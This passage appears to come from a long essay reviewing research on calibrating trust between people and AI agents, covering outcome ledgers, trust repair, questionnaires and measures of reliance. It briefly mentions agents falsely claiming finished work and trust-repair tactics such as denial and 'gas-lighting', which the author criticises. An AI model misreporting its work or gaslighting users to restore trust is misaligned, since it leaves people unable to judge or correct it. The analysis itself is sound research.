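Suppose a developer tells a model "This is not a test, and staff will read your objection" in 100 conversations, and that this is true in 20 of them. A model that knew this record and had no other evidence should give the sentence a 20% chance of being true. The 80 false messages would remove most of the value of the 20 honest ones. Later models would have the same problem, because their training text includes published accounts of such tests. A model that expects nobody to read its objection also has less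 reason to use the official channel. A developer could protect some statements by reserving one phrasing that it never uses falsely, even in tests, and letting an auditor examine the logs. Tests would then be somewhat less realistic, because a model could notice when that phrasing was missing.

### Whether trust is the right aim

Everything so far assumes that matching trust to trustworthiness helps. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers apply this aim far beyond the problems it suits. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, with fog on both paths and a storm coming. An AI tool correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. The tool deserved her trust about which path was shorter, but that was the wrong question to ask.

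Benk and Sokol borrow decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known, even if some probabilities are not. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknown or can't be known. Calibrating trust requires a way to tell whether the AI was right, a standard that doesn't change while the person and the AI talk, and a settled list of options and goals. Large-world problems often lack these. An AI adviser may even change what a person wants, and with it the standard she would use to judge the AI.

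They also separate three levels of decision. The first is the choice itself, such as left or right. The second is how to choose, meaning whether to follow a rule, take a small step, wait, or delegate to an adviser. The third is what the goals and options are. Trusting an AI is a form of delegating, so it is one of several second-level strategies. Researchers who measure only whether people accepted a recommendation have already set the goals and options for them.

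Benk and Sokol consider the objection that trust calibration only needs better mathematics. Guo and colleagues, for example, proposed in 2024 to measure reliance against what an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information. Benk and Sokol answer that this benchmark exists only once someone has fixed the goals and payoffs. That seems right, and it also applies to the delegation threshold, which is undefined until the user can say what success is worth.

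Moving to the higher levels does not remove the need for trust. If the hiker asks an AI to help her list her options, she has to judge whether it tends to leave out important ones, such as turning back. She is then trusting it with a different function, and Lee and See already called for trust to be specific to functions. Large problems also contain small ones that people can check. Nobody can say for certain whether Ruth was right to move her database, but she can find out whether the agent kept the old one as it said it would. In Ma and colleagues' study, what should count as an employee leaving was a large-world question that the data could not answer. But predicting an invented label from the columns used to invent it was plainly an error, and the people who trusted the result were wrong to do so.

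The reply is limited, because nobody can keep a success rate for "listed the right options" as they can for bug fixes. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, even for the systems that researchers had already studied. Benk and Sokol themselves accept that trust matters and that calibrating it works for well-defined problems.

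Their argument changes what an agent should do with a person's stated goals. A protocol that records them only once, at the start, treats every job as a small world. The agent should also ask what the work is for and which alternatives the person has ruled out, and ask again when it finds something that might change the person's answers. Until the person has settled those questions, the agent should give a percentage chance of success only for the parts of the plan whose success the person can define.

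## Adjusting trust as experience accumulates

Confidence reports and promises are useful over time only if their results change what a person hands over next. The simplest way to turn a record into an expectation is to count. Suppose a user knows nothing about an agent and considers every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. Bayes' rule then has the same effect as adding one imagined success and one imagined failure to the real results. After s successes in n tasks, the expected success rate is

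(s + 1) / (n + 2).

The expected success rate is (successes + 1) / (tasks + 2), which is one half before any tasks. After 8 successes in 10 tasks, it is 9/12, or 0.75, a little below the raw 80% because ten tasks are weak evidence. If the next task fails, the rate falls to 9/13, or 0.69, which is below a delegation threshold of 0.7. Each result changes the rate less as the record grows. After 80 successes in 100 tasks, the rate is 0.79, and one more failure lowers it by less than a percentage point.

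The same calculation shows how sure the user can be of the agent's success rate. After 8 successes in 10 tasks, there is about a 69% chance that the true rate is above 0.7. After 80 in 100, the chance is roughly 98%. Only the expected rate matters for a single task, but the remaining doubt should affect how much she checks and whether she commits to a hundred more tasks at once.

### When the count misleads

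Suppose six of the 10 tasks were easy and four were hard, and the agent completed all the easy ones and two of the hard ones. If the user counts the two groups separately, the expected success rates are 7/8 for easy tasks and 3/6 for hard ones, so with a threshold of 0.7 she should do the hard ones herself. If she used the pooled rate of 0.75, she would delegate everything. Pooling also makes an agent appear to get worse when the user moves on to harder work. But every split leaves fewer results in each group, so it makes sense to split the record only where difficulty plausibly changes whether to delegate. Ruth might keep one count for databases under a million records and another for larger ones.

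Unchecked outcomes do more damage to the estimate. If an agent gets 70 of 100 tasks right and the user notices only half the failures, she records 85 successes and expects a success rate of 0.84. Full checking would have given her 0.70. She should leave unchecked tasks out of the count rather than record them as successes. Even that works only if the tasks she checks resemble the ones she doesn't. If she checks only work that looks suspicious, her estimate will be too low, which is a reason to let software choose a random sample. The record also omits every task she did herself, since she sees the agent's results only when she delegates.

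Many users keep no such record. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did, yet 41% reported that agents often claimed to be finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

A model update causes a different problem, because the old results may describe a system that no longer exists. Ruth's agent had succeeded in 44 of 50 migrations, which gives an expected rate of 0.87. Suppose its developer replaces the model and the new version fails three of its next five jobs. The full record still gives 47/57, or 0.82, and Ruth carries on delegating. She could instead let each old result count for a fraction w of a new one:

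(w × old successes + new successes + 1) / (w × old tasks + new tasks + 2).

With w = 0.2, the 50 old jobs count as 10. The expected rate is 0.82 just after the update and 0.69 after the five new jobs. That is below a threshold of 0.7, so Ruth stops delegating. Setting w to zero discards the old record, which is too drastic for an update that changes little.

### Goodwill, agreements and repair

The most developed theory of how trust changes over a long working relationship with a machine comes from de Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, which also covers software agents. Their central concept is relationship equity, a store of goodwill between two parties that rises with each positive act and falls with each negative one. They adapted it from John Gottman's research on couples, which tracked the balance of positive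 and negative behaviour over time. A pair with plenty of equity can withstand a failure, but even a small one may shake a pair with negative equity.

When equity is low, the two parties tend to rely on formal work agreements, which have the same core as the commitments described earlier. As equity grows, de Visser and colleagues expect informal habits to replace many of these agreements.

Some of this matches the count. One failure should reduce trust less after a long good record, just as it changes an estimate based on 80 successes in 100 less than one based on 8 in 10. But equity also grows through jokes, politeness and shows of vulnerability, none of which is evidence that an agent can migrate a database. People could come to excuse a friendly agent's failures out of goodwill when its record doesn't justify it. The drift towards informal habits is also risky, because people would drop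 the written limits just when they had stopped watching closely. A protocol should base delegation decisions on the outcome record, not on goodwill, and keep formal limits on anything irreversible however well the relationship is going.

In this theory, the agent helps calibrate trust by comparing its estimate of how well it will do with its estimate of what its partner expects. If it expects to fall short, it can dampen trust beforehand by warning the person, admitting low confidence or asking for help. After a failure that neither the agent nor the person expected, it tries to repair trust. Repeated unnecessary warnings can push trust below the warranted level. De Visser and colleagues also recommend dampening trust after a lucky guess or an unnoticed mistake, when the person would otherwise have no reason to trust the agent less.

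The 15 methods of trust repair listed by de Visser and colleagues need more caution. They include apologies and explanations, but also denial, blaming someone else, playing down the error and "gas-lighting", which they define as stating that no error occurred. Several of these could restore trust after a real failure without making the next one less likely. Repair is appropriate only when trust has fallen below what the agent deserves, and some loss of trust after a real failure is usually correct. The theory can't be used to calculate how much, because de Visser and colleagues deliberately left the measurement of trust open and describe the model as not yet ready for computation.

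It also doesn't define when one experience ends and the next begins. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) does so by dividing teamwork into performance episodes, periods in which work accumulates and feedback becomes available. The results of each episode feed into the next. In the paper's example, an AI monitoring a radio telescope flags a reading it can't identify, and the episode ends when a person acts on the alert or gives feedback. For Ruth's migration, a sensible end is the close of the week she waited for hidden errors to appear. Without an agreed end, the agent would count Sunday's completion message as a success, and Ruth might count Thursday's discovery of a fault as a separate event.

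### CRiDiT, a test of continuous adjustment

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that estimates, during use, how trustworthy the system is (M) and how much the user trusts it (H). The chatbot intervenes when the two differ by more than a set margin, treating the user as overtrusting if H is higher and undertrusting if H is lower. The margin was 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring.

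M starts at 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. After that it changes only when a human observer labels an event as good or bad for trust and rates its severity. The software combines these labels using Dempster–Shafer theory, which divides belief among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided". M is the trustworthy share plus half the undecided share, so a starting split of 0.85 trustworthy and 0.15 undecided gives 0.925. When two pieces of evidence conflict, the method divides the conflicting belief between them in proportion, so that a strong piece of bad evidence still counts when there are many good ones.

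The initial value of H comes from a questionnaire. At each step, the software updates H from the user's decision to accept or reject the answer and from four ratings: the user's self-confidence, the answer's reliability, its predictability and how critical the task is. The decision has about 85% of the weight, so H mostly measures reliance, which can differ from trust. Ding and colleagues also failed to reverse the scores for questionnaire items about privacy concern and risk aversion, so a more worried user starts with a higher H.

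The software shows a fixed message that tells overtrusting users to verify the output and undertrusting users that the system generally performs well. A researcher can also add prompt instructions that make the chatbot correct an error, explain more or state its limits. In the pilot, 15 people worked through 144 steps across the three kinds of task while researchers secretly inserted flaws into some answers.

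The fixed message had very little effect. H stayed the same at 21 of the 26 steps where the message appeared alone to someone the software considered overtrusting. Injected flaws did not reliably lower trust either, since H did not change after 16 of the 25. Those users may have missed the flaw or thought it unimportant, and H may be too coarse to reflect a small doubt.

Corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases where the software had detected overtrust, while explanations that added information without fixing anything did so in one case out of four. The measurement partly produces the result for corrections, because the observer's label for a correction always raises M. In three of the six cases the person's trust (H) rose too, and the gap narrowed because M rose more. That is a good outcome, but it requires someone to know where the error is. Researchers also chose when to intervene,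 so Ding and colleagues don't claim that the corrections caused the change.

The starting value caused a more basic problem. H began at 0.66 on average, well below 0.925, so the software classified all 15 people as undertrusting before the chatbot had answered anything. Its rules called for telling them they could rely on the chatbot. A benchmark score doesn't measure how well the chatbot does the task at hand, and Ding and colleagues conclude that a future version should start from evidence about that kind of task or leave the status undefined until enough evidence has accumulated.

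They also caution that they chose the constants behind M to make trust move plausibly during piloting, without deriving them from data or checking how much the results depend on them. In one logged session, these constants made M fall from 0.925 to 0.730 after a single injected flaw. In a simple count of successes and failures, one failure has that effect only if the earlier record amounts to fewer than four tasks. With constants that gave the benchmark more weight, the same behaviour would have been recorded as less overtrust.

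The margins also failed to work as intended. Ding and colleagues set the strictest margin for legal work because errors there seemed most serious, yet the legal sessions triggered the fewest interventions, at 64% of steps compared with 82% for the financial ones. A margin between two numbers has no consistent meaning when they come from different scales. The delegation threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what success and failure are worth to the user.

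### How users change with experience

Records of real use show that experienced users give agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time. At that level of experience, they also interrupted it in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

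Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, though as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work. People who reach 750 sessions have also chosen to keep using the product, so they may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

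Turn length suggests the same pattern. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew smoothly, with no jump when a better model was released. Anthropic takes this as a sign that factors besides model capability contributed, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements. If growing trust explains much of the increase, users were applying their experience with older models to new ones without a visible pause.

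More automatic approval doesn't by itself show whether trust has become better or worse calibrated. One user may approve everything because she has moved the work to a copy of the project where nothing can be lost. Another may have seen the agent run safe commands for months, and a third may just be tired of the prompts. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the agent did in the approved sessions, how much damage a failure would have done, and whether the user would have caught it.

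Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved an agent's actions one by one, and researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a person with the average block rate would stop one about every 7,400 prompts. Someone who stops reviewing each action therefore loses little protection, and may have correctly judged both the agent's reliability and her own as a reviewer.

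The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the artificial project, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its product. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several plans have run by default in "auto mode", in which a separate classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Users can still choose another mode, but a rise in automatic approval after that date partly reflects the new default, so it is even weaker evidence about trust.

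People push back when a question seems worth their attention. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Similarly, in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users of coding agents preferred check-ins at key milestones, and another two wanted them only for something risky or unexpected.

Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code often approved some type of action without close review, not significantly fewer than the 67% among other developers. A good record of reviewed code is weak evidence about how an agent behaves elsewhere, because actions such as reading secret files may leave no trace in the code. Developers who granted more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not compensate with more safeguards.

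How much autonomy developers granted also depended more on the developer than on the activity. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation, and differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for about 2%. If developers based their trust on an agent's strengths, autonomy would probably vary more by activity. But neither factor explains the other 70% of the variation, some of which may come from individual developers adjusting sensibly to their own projects. The data are also self-reports from volunteers, so they can't show whether any particular approval was a mistake.

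### Apologies, corrections, updates and old evidence

A protocol has to specify in advance how each of these events affects the record, because that choice can determine whether the agent keeps its work.

An apology should not change any counts in the ledger. The agent should name the failure and give the cause if the logs establish it, or say "cause unknown" if they don't. It should apologize even if nobody has noticed the failure. A promise to do better goes into the ledger with a test, like any other promise. Trust recovers as later tasks succeed.

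The count of first attempts should keep a failure even after the agent corrects it. Suppose the agent with 8 successes in 10 tasks fails the eleventh and then repairs the damage. Its expected success rate is 0.77 if the software rewrites the failure as a success, 0.71 if it counts the repair as an extra successful task, and 0.69 if it leaves the failure as it stands. If the user's threshold is 0.7, the agent keeps the work under the first two rules, although it has become no better at getting a task right the first time. A separate entry can record who found the error, how long the repair took and whether it held. That entry can still help the agent keep the work, because a failure that it reliably finds and reverses does the user less harm, which lowers her threshold.

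When the model changes, the surrounding software should announce it before the next task, because the agent may not detect the change. The parties should agree on w before then. No study described here establishes what w should be. A practical approach is to start with a low w, rerun a fixed set of earlier tasks, including some that failed, and raise w if the new version does about as well. Permissions shouldn't carry over automatically either. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had either bypassed its permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A user who did either should have to confirm that choice for the new version, at least for actions she can't undo.

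Evidence should lose weight over time even when nobody has announced an update, since tasks and connected software change too. One way is to multiply all the old counts by 0.9 each month. A result then has about 28% of its original weight after a year, and an agent that does 10 tasks a month never has more than 100 tasks' worth of evidence behind it. Serious failures need an exception, because a few rare failures barely affect an average. If an agent once deleted a database, that entry should stay until someone has fixed the cause and tested the fix.

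As old results fade, the formula's estimate drifts back towards one half, which can make an agent that has been idle for years look unreliable. The software should then report that it has too little recent evidence and suggest a small trial. People's records should fade in the same way. If Ruth's colleague missed several promised checks two years ago and has kept every promise since, the agent has no good reason to keep asking him for extra assurances.

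## Measuring whether trust is calibrated

A ledger of outcomes shows how an agent has performed, but not whether a user's trust matches that performance. Researchers usually try to measure this by asking people how much they trust the AI, or by counting how often they follow it or how many answers they get right. Any of these measures can rise without people getting better at telling good advice from bad.

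### What a trust questionnaire can show

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Trust between People and Automation scale, the questionnaire researchers in this field use most. People rate 12 statements from 1 to 7. Seven statements, such as "I am confident in the AI", express trust, and five express distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published the scale in 2000, found that the two sets of ratings were almost perfect opposites. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

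In the test, 1,485 people each watched a video of a self-driving car and a video of a chatbot. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian, and the bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. Average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the difference was similar for the cars. So the scale can detect a large difference in trustworthiness. It is unknown whether it could detect the difference between an agent that succeeds 70% of the time and one that succeeds 80%, though differences of that size often determine whether to delegate.

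The ratings did not support using a single score. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of perfect opposition, and a statistical model with one underlying attitude fitted the ratings poorly. A model with separate trust and distrust fitted better, though it still missed one of the researchers' cut-offs for a good fit. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two scores and never combining them. A combined score can make very different users look alike. Someone who rates every trust and every distrust statement 6, perhaps because she uses the AI heavily and checks everything, gets 4.3, while a newcomer who rates them all 2 because he has no opinion yet gets 3.7.

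This provides some support for the two-part view of trust that Visser and colleagues favour. It isn't conclusive, because people may respond differently to negatively worded statements on any subject, and that alone could produce two factors.

Neither score measures calibration, since the scale doesn't link a 4.57 to a success rate. The participants also only watched videos, so we can't tell from this test whether the scores predict reliance. Even people's ratings of their own reliance are only modestly related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI's recommendations. People who made more use of the underlying evidence also reported relying on the AI less. A protocol that gets users to check sources might therefore lower their ratings while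 improving their decisions.

Trust scores can still show that one group trusts a system less than another group does, but even a rise as sharp as the one in the simulated chemical spill doesn't show that trust became better calibrated.

### The gap between expected and actual success

A better question asks for a number that someone can later compare with results, such as "How many of the next 20 tasks will the agent get right?" The simplest measure of miscalibrated trust is then

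gap = expected success rate − actual success rate.

A user who expects 16 successes in 20 and sees 14 has a gap of +10 percentage points, which is overtrust. A negative gap is undertrust.

Errors can cancel out in an overall gap. The agent in the opening example succeeded on 90% of its 60 easier tasks and 50% of its 40 harder ones, or 74% overall. A user who expects 74% on every task has a gap of zero, yet she underestimates the agent by 16 points on the easier tasks and overestimates it by 24 on the harder ones. Her average absolute error is about 19 points. She should give a separate estimate for each kind of task. Even then, the gap measures what she believes, and she may not act on it.

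### Following the AI and getting answers right

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. The AI is right on 70 questions. The person's first answers are right on 60, and she is equally accurate on the questions the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Her first answer and the AI's are therefore both right on 42 questions and both wrong on 12. On 28 only the AI is right, and on 18 only she is.

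At baseline she follows 60% of the AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong, and otherwise keeps her own answer. She gets 66 answers right on average. Under protocol A the AI words every answer more confidently, so she follows 80% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong, and gets 68 right. Protocol B gives her information that helps her spot the AI's mistakes, so she follows 80% of the right advice but only 30% of the wrong advice, and gets 77 right.

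Accuracy rises under both protocols. Under A it rises only because the AI is right more often than she is, and she would get even more right, 70, by following it blindly. Her confidence might well rise too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which three ways of reducing overreliance generally failed to make reliance more appropriate, and people in some conditions became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

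Counting how often she agrees with the AI is even less informative. Her final answer matches the AI's on about 82 questions at baseline, 91 under protocol A and 82 under protocol B. Her agreement is about the same at baseline and under B, even though she gets 11 more questions right under B.

These measures are nevertheless common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which 16 reported accuracy, eight reported agreement and eight reported how often people changed their answers. The review excluded studies that used only such measures, so they are probably more common in the wider field than in this sample.

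Measures of "appropriate reliance" aren't necessarily better. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives a common definition of the term as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, and the traditional approach labels reliance appropriate in exactly the four where the final answer is right. The measure therefore equals the accuracy of the final answers, which protocol A improves by two points.

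*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with results close to protocol A. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

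### Switching and holding firm

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use the person's first answer:

relative AI reliance = (times she switched to the AI's right answer) / (times she was first wrong and the AI was right)

relative self-reliance = (times she kept her right answer) / (times she was first right and the AI was wrong).

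Questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start are left out, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or would have given the same answer anyway.

In the example, relative AI reliance goes from 60% at baseline to 80% under both protocols. Relative self-reliance falls from 40% to 20% under A and rises to 70% under B. Together they determine her score:

right answers = 42 + 28 × (relative AI reliance) + 18 × (relative self-reliance).

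Under protocol A, she corrects 5.6 more of her mistakes than at baseline, but she also abandons 3.6 more right answers. If abandoning a right answer does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, A is worse than no protocol, even though accuracy rose. A doctor who had correctly seen a cancer and then deferred to the AI might well give abandoned right answers that much weight.

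To test the measures, Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw an AI's answer after giving their own, and about half also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

| | Answer only | Answer with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
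| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same group also rejected about 70% of the right advice that contradicted them, so they seem mostly to have been stubborn. The two measures need to be read together, because anyone who never changes her mind scores 100% on self-reliance.

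The researchers also argue that the highlights did more than make people follow the AI more often, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. They may be right, but a purely indiscriminate increase in following the AI would have lowered self-reliance by about nine points, and a fall of that size is within the margin of error. The effect on confidence is also unclear, because the text reports a larger rise with highlights while the printed averages show a smaller one.

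Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither group in their experiment met that standard. In the example, B meets it by scoring 77 to the AI's 70, while A falls short. But whether someone meets the standard depends heavily on the AI's accuracy. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, a person who followed 80% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice would score 87 and fail, even though they were no less skilled.

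### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard method for studying how people pick out a faint signal from noise, gives discrimination a single number. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to advice by treating right advice as the signal. The hit rate H is the share of right advice a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong advice she accepts. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

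bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A person with zero sensitivity accepts right and wrong advice equally often. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice.

On questions where the person and the AI disagree, H is the same as relative AI reliance, and F is 100% minus relative self-reliance.

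| | Baseline | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 66 | 68 | 77 |
| Final answers that match the AI's | 82 | 91 | 82 |
| Right advice followed (H) | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong advice followed (F) | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Bias | −0.25 | −0.84 | −0.16 |

Protocol A changed only her bias, while Protocol B raised her sensitivity to about 1.4. The same formula, applied to the group averages in the hotel experiment, gives a sensitivity of about 0.04 without highlights and 0.23 with them. Both are close to zero, so even if the highlights helped people discriminate, they didn't help much.

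Leaving out the questions on which the person and the AI agreed changes the result. An analyst who counted every final answer that matched the AI's would get a baseline hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 76%, for a sensitivity of about 0.3. The person would appear to have some skill at judging advice, when in fact she was following it at random and the sensitivity came from her own knowledge of the questions.

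Small samples are another problem. Protocol B's 1.4 comes from 28 questions with right advice and 18 with wrong advice, so a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.6 to 2.2. And if she had rejected all 18 pieces of wrong advice, z(0) would be minus infinity. A common remedy, given in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total, which turns 0 out of 18 into 0.5 out of 19, or 2.6%.

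A user who delegates a whole task never gives a first answer, so the measures of switching and holding firm don't apply to her. Sensitivity still applies if a hit means handing over a task the agent completes and a false alarm means handing over one it fails. Calculating it requires an estimate of how the agent would have done on the tasks she kept, which random audits can provide. The user in the opening example who delegated only the 60 tasks reported at 90% has a hit rate of 73%, a false-alarm rate of 23% and a sensitivity of about 1.35. She made the best possible use of the reports, so a higher sensitivity would have required better reports.

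### Comparing people with the best possible decision-maker

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures two things that sensitivity doesn't: how much a person's mistakes lower her score, and how much better anyone could have done with the same information. It starts from a contradiction in the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Under protocol A, the person scores 68 and the AI alone would score 70, which suggests that she relies on the AI too little. But she also accepts four fifths of the wrong advice that contradicts her, which suggests that she relies on it too much.

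They define the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, and then compare four scores:

- R₀, the better of always following the AI and never following it
- R, the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers and makes the best use of them
- Rᵐ, the best score available to someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did
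- B, the real person's score.

The difference R − R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. It serves as the unit for two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases. In the example, R₀ is 70. If the information on the screen is enough, in principle, to settle every disagreement, the ideal decision-maker gets everything right except the 12 questions both sides got wrong, so R is 88.

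| | Baseline | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Best score at that level (Rᵐ) | 87.6 | 79.2 | 87.8 |
| Actual score (B) | 66 | 68 | 77 |
| Answers lost through how often she followed | 0.4 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| Answers lost through which advice she followed | 21.6 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

The two losses are the last two rows divided by R − R₀, which is 18. The baseline reliance level was almost ideal, and nearly all the person's losses came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading her to follow it more often was the wrong remedy.

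The table also shows a weakness in the split, because discrimination loss falls by almost half under A even though her sensitivity stays at zero. Someone who follows nearly all advice has few choices left to get wrong, and at 100% reliance the discrimination loss is zero. Reporting sensitivity alongside discrimination loss is therefore safer.

The right amount of reliance also depends on what the person could have known. If the screen gave no hint about which answers were wrong, the ideal decision-maker would follow the AI every time, and A's 80% would be too low. With full information, the ideal level drops to 61%, so 80% is too high. Researchers usually can't tell which situation applies. When every case is unique, treating the recorded outcomes as known gives an upper bound, like the 88 here, that benefits from hindsight. For a lower bound, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and find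 the best choice for each group.

A reanalysis applied this method to three published experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The AI's explanations did not improve their performance, and the original researchers suspected this was because the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Lowering their trust in the AI on every question would not have addressed that problem.

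In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers, so no protocol could have shown much benefit. The last experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, and compared answering before seeing the AI's recommendation with seeing it from the start. Answering first brought the amount of reliance closer to ideal, but discrimination loss was slightly higher, which is a reason not to expect too much from making people commit to an answer.

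Guo and colleagues restrict the choice to the person's answer or the AI's, which doesn't suit estimates such as a price, where people can settle on a value in between. Their discrimination loss also combines misjudging the AI with misjudging oneself. These errors need different remedies, since better reports from the AI would only help people judge the AI.

### The AI's reliance on the person

All these measures can also be applied to an agent's trust in people, although the studies above use them only for people's trust in agents. An agent's gap is how often it expects a person to be right, or to keep her word, minus how often she does. In the repeated game described earlier, language models estimated a 69% chance that students would carry out choices they had announced but not yet made. The students did so 40% of the time, a gap of +29 points.

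In that game, sensitivity is more informative than accuracy. A hit is a correct prediction that a student would keep her statement, and a false alarm is the same prediction about a statement she broke. When the models were given only earlier choices, their hit rate was 76% and their false-alarm rate was 35%, for a sensitivity of about 1.1. When they were also given the conversation, the rates rose to 95% and 83%, and sensitivity fell to about 0.7. The models had become slightly worse at telling honest statements from dishonest ones, although their accuracy had barely changed. These rates pool many students and eight models, so individual models may differ.

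When a person corrects an agent, relative AI reliance corresponds to how often the agent gives up a wrong answer for the person's right one, and self-reliance corresponds to how often it keeps a right answer when the person objects. An agent that accepts 95% of right corrections and 90% of wrong ones looks cooperative, but its sensitivity (d′) is only about 0.4.

These measures should cover only claims of fact. If Ruth tells her agent to keep the old database and the agent thinks this is wasteful, it does not fail at discrimination by obeying her, because the decision is hers.

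It also helps to measure each side's skill at the task separately from its skill at judging its partner. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives the person and the system separate sensitivities for detecting the same signal. If a person rarely spots errors in code, an agent that ignores her objections to its code may be judging her correctly. An agent is easier to test than a person in one respect, because a researcher can run the same case many times with and without the person's message and see what the message changed.

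### When nobody knows the right answer

Every measure here except the trust questionnaire and simple agreement rates requires someone to judge whether the advice, or the person's claim, was right. Often that judge is fallible too. If the reviewers who mark the 100 questions mislabeled one in ten at random, Protocol B's sensitivity would appear to be about 1.05 instead of 1.4, and a small but real improvement could be indistinguishable from chance. Mistakes that the reviewers share with the AI are worse, because they make accepting wrong advice look like a hit. Reviewers should therefore mark answers without seeing what the AI said.

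Even "following the advice" is hard to define when the task is writing. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 people wrote answers to staff questions with a language model's help. They could keep the model's text, edit it or delete parts of it. Often they added it to their own answer when that answer was already correct, even if the two conflicted. The combined answer counts as neither accepting nor rejecting the advice. An evaluator could divide it into separate claims and apply the measures to each one, provided there is a source to check them against, such as the company documents in this study.

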